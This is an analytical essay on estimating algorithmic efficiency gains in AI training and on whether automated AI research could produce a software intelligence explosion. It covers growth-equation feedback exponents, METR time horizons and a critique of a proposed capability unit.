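In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Like total factor productivity, this figure is a residual. Researchers record each model's performance, training compute and release date, and credit software with whatever improvement the compute does not explain. Parker Whitfill, cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), objects that models trained with more compute also tend to have better software. Correcting for this could cut the estimate by about a factor of ten.

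For a time, newer estimates seemed to agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply the required compute halves every six to eight months. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. After setting aside the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, the paper attributed about a threefold gain a year to algorithms. But it measured the cost of using models, whereas Ho and co-authors measured the compute needed to train them, so the similar numbers do not confirm each other.

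Estimates in the wider literature agree much less. Epoch AI found estimates of efficiency gains in the first stage of training that range from 1.1× to 300× per year. Its own best guess, which covers all stages, is 10× per year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The result also depends on the method of averaging. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a separate trend for each level of capability. A weighted average of these trends gives about 60× per year, while their median gives 16×. Over three years, these rates compound to gains of 216,000× and about 4,000×.

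### Gains that depend on scale

The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold each year, the newer software should need only about a millionth of the compute for the same result. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two designs do not look that different.

To look for the missing innovations, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Most saved less than half. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold increase in efficiency, but the improvements together achieved only 7.9-fold. Including other researchers' estimates for changes the team had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000.

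Much of the gap could come from one innovation whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. That innovation is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was introduced in 2017 and replaced an older type of network called the LSTM. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to runs of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for notable models in 2023. They estimated a 352-fold gain at that size from the switch to the Transformer alone, and a 3,360-fold gain from all the innovations together. This is a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and fewer than 10^17 for LSTMs.

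If the gains from an algorithm depend on scale, no single number describes its efficiency. Suppose a new algorithm is 10 times as efficient as an old one in a run of 10^20 operations, and 100 times as efficient in a run of 10^24. A company that uses the new algorithm throughout and enlarges its runs by a factor of 4.1 a year, the historical pace that Gundlach and colleagues cite, gets from the smaller run to the larger in six and a half years. Its software efficiency rises by 42% a year with no further invention if measured against the old algorithm, and stays the same if measured against the new one.

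Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect in a sequence of modern designs. They estimate that efficiency grows by 63% a year when they compare each model with an LSTM, and by 0% when they compare it with a standard Transformer.

This problem affects effective compute as a whole less than it affects the two components. In the example, the company's runs grew from 10^20 to 10^24 operations, or from 10^21 to 10^26 in units of the old algorithm. If the new algorithm's advantage grows smoothly with scale, a fixed formula converts one unit to the other, so forecasts in either unit give the same date for any singularity. But the split between hardware and software depends on the unit, and forecasters need that split to ask whether software could improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips. If the company's runs were limited to 10^20 operations, it would never get the second tenfold gain.

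### From efficiency to research labour

Efficiency enters the growth equation through the number of AI researchers a company can run. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, consider AI systems that can do research as well as people. If better software halves the computing each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Research labour L is therefore computing power C multiplied by software efficiency A:

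L = CA

Replacing L with CA in Jones's equation, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, δC^λ is constant, and the feedback exponent is 1 + λ − β. Efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date if λ, the return to adding researchers, exceeds β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The table assumes that efficiency is tripling each year when AI takes over the research.

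| λ | β | Feedback exponent | Efficiency after 4.55 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Infinite |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 148 times the starting level |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 32 times the starting level |

Davidson and colleagues add feedback between fields of research, and between economic output and research spending. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough.

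Li and colleagues took their values of λ and β, 1.40 and 1.01, from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which averaged estimates from three fields of AI research. But a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers produce 2.6 times as much, whereas Jones assumed that they produce at most twice as much because some duplicate each other's work. Lowering λ to 1 without changing β reduces the exponent from 1.39 to 0.99, just too low for a singularity. That exponent may be too low, because the ratio λ/β is easier to estimate than either value alone. Keeping the ratio the same lowers β to 0.72 and gives an exponent of 1.28. If efficiency is doubling every 4.5 months at the start, the singularity then comes after about 23 months, instead of 17 with the original values.

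The ratio is uncertain. A singularity requires it to be above 1, and the central estimates for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of the fields extend down to 0.73 and 0.38.

Forecasters can also estimate the ratio by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional way to infer whether the feedback loop would explode. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, which favours an explosion. The result depends heavily on the efficiency estimates, which are disputed. If efficiency growth of 3 times a year implies a ratio of 1, growth of 2 times a year implies 0.63 and growth of 10 times implies 2.1. Epoch AI's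 plausible range includes all three growth rates.

### More researchers or better ones

The equation L = CA concerns how efficiently a company can run AI researchers, but Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates measure how efficiently companies can train them. More efficient training improves the researchers rather than increasing their number. They assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to training efficiency, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. With their values of λ and β, progress accelerates only if each doubling of training efficiency raises effective research labour by more than 65%.

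They say the estimated ratio could be too high or too low. It could be too high because compute grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover, so some of the apparent software progress may have depended on larger training runs. It could be too low because most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, and because better researchers might achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could.

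Such a model leaves out changes in ability, as an estimate of the number of AI systems working as researchers shows. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, with an allowance for a tenfold error either way. Doubling the efficiency would raise the number to 40 million without changing their ability.

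Ord therefore calls the process an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, and says that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. He regards the efficiency model as a kind of lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. The distinction depends partly on what intelligence means. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines it as the ability to learn many skills efficiently. By that definition, a system that needs less data and computation to learn something is more intelligent, but a system that only costs less to run may not be.

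### How long a task an AI system can complete

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their capability by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long skilled people need for a range of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and fits a curve of how each system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

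According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Recent growth has been faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, puts it at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months.

These differences matter when forecasters extrapolate to whole research projects. A project that takes one person three months involves about 500 hours of work, which is roughly five doublings from a horizon of 16 hours. At the three recorded paces, AI systems would reach a 500-hour horizon in 15, 18 or 35 months.

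Ord notes that METR's longest tasks take people 16 hours, and that METR says it cannot estimate time horizons beyond that length. The best AI systems are already close to this limit, since Chan and colleagues report that these systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. METR's measurements are also least certain for the longest tasks, because it timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. METR also found that the trend in time horizons depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

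Even with unlimited tasks, a system could reach an infinite horizon just by becoming more reliable. Suppose it has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work. If it makes one such mistake per 10 hours on average, its horizon is 6.9 hours, and at one per 100 hours, it is 69 hours. If it stopped making them, its horizon would be infinite. Ord concludes that an infinite horizon would only show that a system is perfectly reliable, at any length, on the kinds of task METR uses. The system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and another system might solve much harder problems.

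*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum discussion, uses a variant of the measure that gives Claude an absurd horizon of about 840,000 years. The underlying question was whether AI success rates would eventually decline as gradually with task length as human ones do, and one contributor writes that this had basically happened with Claude 4.5. When the lines for AI and human success rates are nearly parallel, they can cross very far away or not at all, so a tiny change in either slope can move the horizon by thousands of years.

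### A proposed unit of capability

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to give capability itself a standard unit. They begin with an AI system's loss, a score for its errors, on each task in a fixed set of benchmarks. They divide each loss L by L*, the lowest loss they consider achievable on that task. Capability is then

I = S − Σ w log(L/L*)

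where the weights w add up to 1, and S is the value of the sum at a chosen reference date. Capability is therefore zero on that date. A gain of 1 means that the typical ratio of L to L* has fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

If L* really is the lowest achievable loss, the sum cannot fall below zero, so capability in this unit cannot exceed S and can never become infinite. For example, if every loss on the reference date is three times the minimum, S is 1.10, and capability can never rise above 1.10. But Jafari and colleagues also count it as a singularity if the speed of improvement becomes infinite while capability stays finite, and that remains possible in their unit.

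The main test Jafari and colleagues use is based on the growth elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%. In the simple growth equation, this is the feedback exponent, so a lasting value above 1 points to a finite-time singularity. They state that the elasticity stays the same under any choice of benchmark weights and any rescaling of the losses that preserves their order. They also treat two capability measures as equivalent if they differ only by a constant.

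But adding a constant changes the elasticity. Suppose capability grows exponentially, with dI/dt = I, so its elasticity is 1 at every level. If someone records J = I + 10 instead, J rises at the same speed as I, so dJ/dt = J − 10 and the elasticity becomes J/(J − 10).

| I | J | Elasticity measured with I | Elasticity measured with J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 110 | 1 | 1.1 |

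Someone who used J would mistake ordinary exponential growth for strong evidence of a coming singularity. The official unit can lead to the opposite error because it sets capability to zero on the reference date. The logarithm of capability is undefined on that date, and soon afterwards the elasticity is close to zero even if the system is improving explosively.

Jafari and colleagues are right that adding a constant cannot change whether a quantity becomes infinite, and the constant matters less as capability grows. But a company applying the test would have only a few years of data, where the zero point matters most. Jafari and colleagues propose repeating the test with a second, separate set of benchmarks. That would help to detect an unrepresentative choice of tasks, but not the error in the zero point, because both sets would start from zero on the reference date.

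### Measuring the research itself

Efficiency measures have an advantage over general capability scores and most older proxies because they track something that directly speeds up research. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many equally good AI researchers, the research workforce doubles, however knowledge is defined. A rise in the number of scientific papers, by contrast, may not make the next discovery any easier.

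Defining A as the factor by which software multiplies research labour also answers part of the complaint that feedback exponents depend on an arbitrary scale. If someone recorded the square of efficiency instead, labour would be proportional to the square root of the recorded value, and the equation would have to change to match. The definition fixes the scale, so the growth rate of A has a definite meaning, provided that researchers measure this factor and not a loosely related one.

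A more direct test would be to give AI systems and human experts the same research problems and compare how much computing each needs for experiments. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems can already predict better than experts which research ideas will work.

If a shortage of compute for experiments limits AI research, a system that reaches the same results with half as many experiments helps as much as doubling that compute. The size of this gain could differ on longer or harder projects, just as the Transformer's advantage depended on the size of the training run.

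A still more direct measure is how much AI speeds up research as a whole. Chan and colleagues project that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if AI took over all AI research, returns stayed at the level of their central estimates and nothing else held progress back.

To estimate how much AI already speeds up a company's research, forecasters must know how fast the company would have progressed without it, which nobody can observe. Records of AI use are not enough to work this out. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If those tasks had once taken 26% of the time and now took none, research would go 35% faster. But AI may also speed up the other tasks, or do work that nobody would otherwise have done. Li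 and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. An agent's workday may produce much more or much less than a person's, and OpenAI was also using more computing power, which could have sped up research by itself.

Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring AI companies to report standard indicators of research automation. To estimate the returns to research effort, analysts would need to know how each company divides its spending among human researchers, computing for experiments, and computing to run AI researchers.
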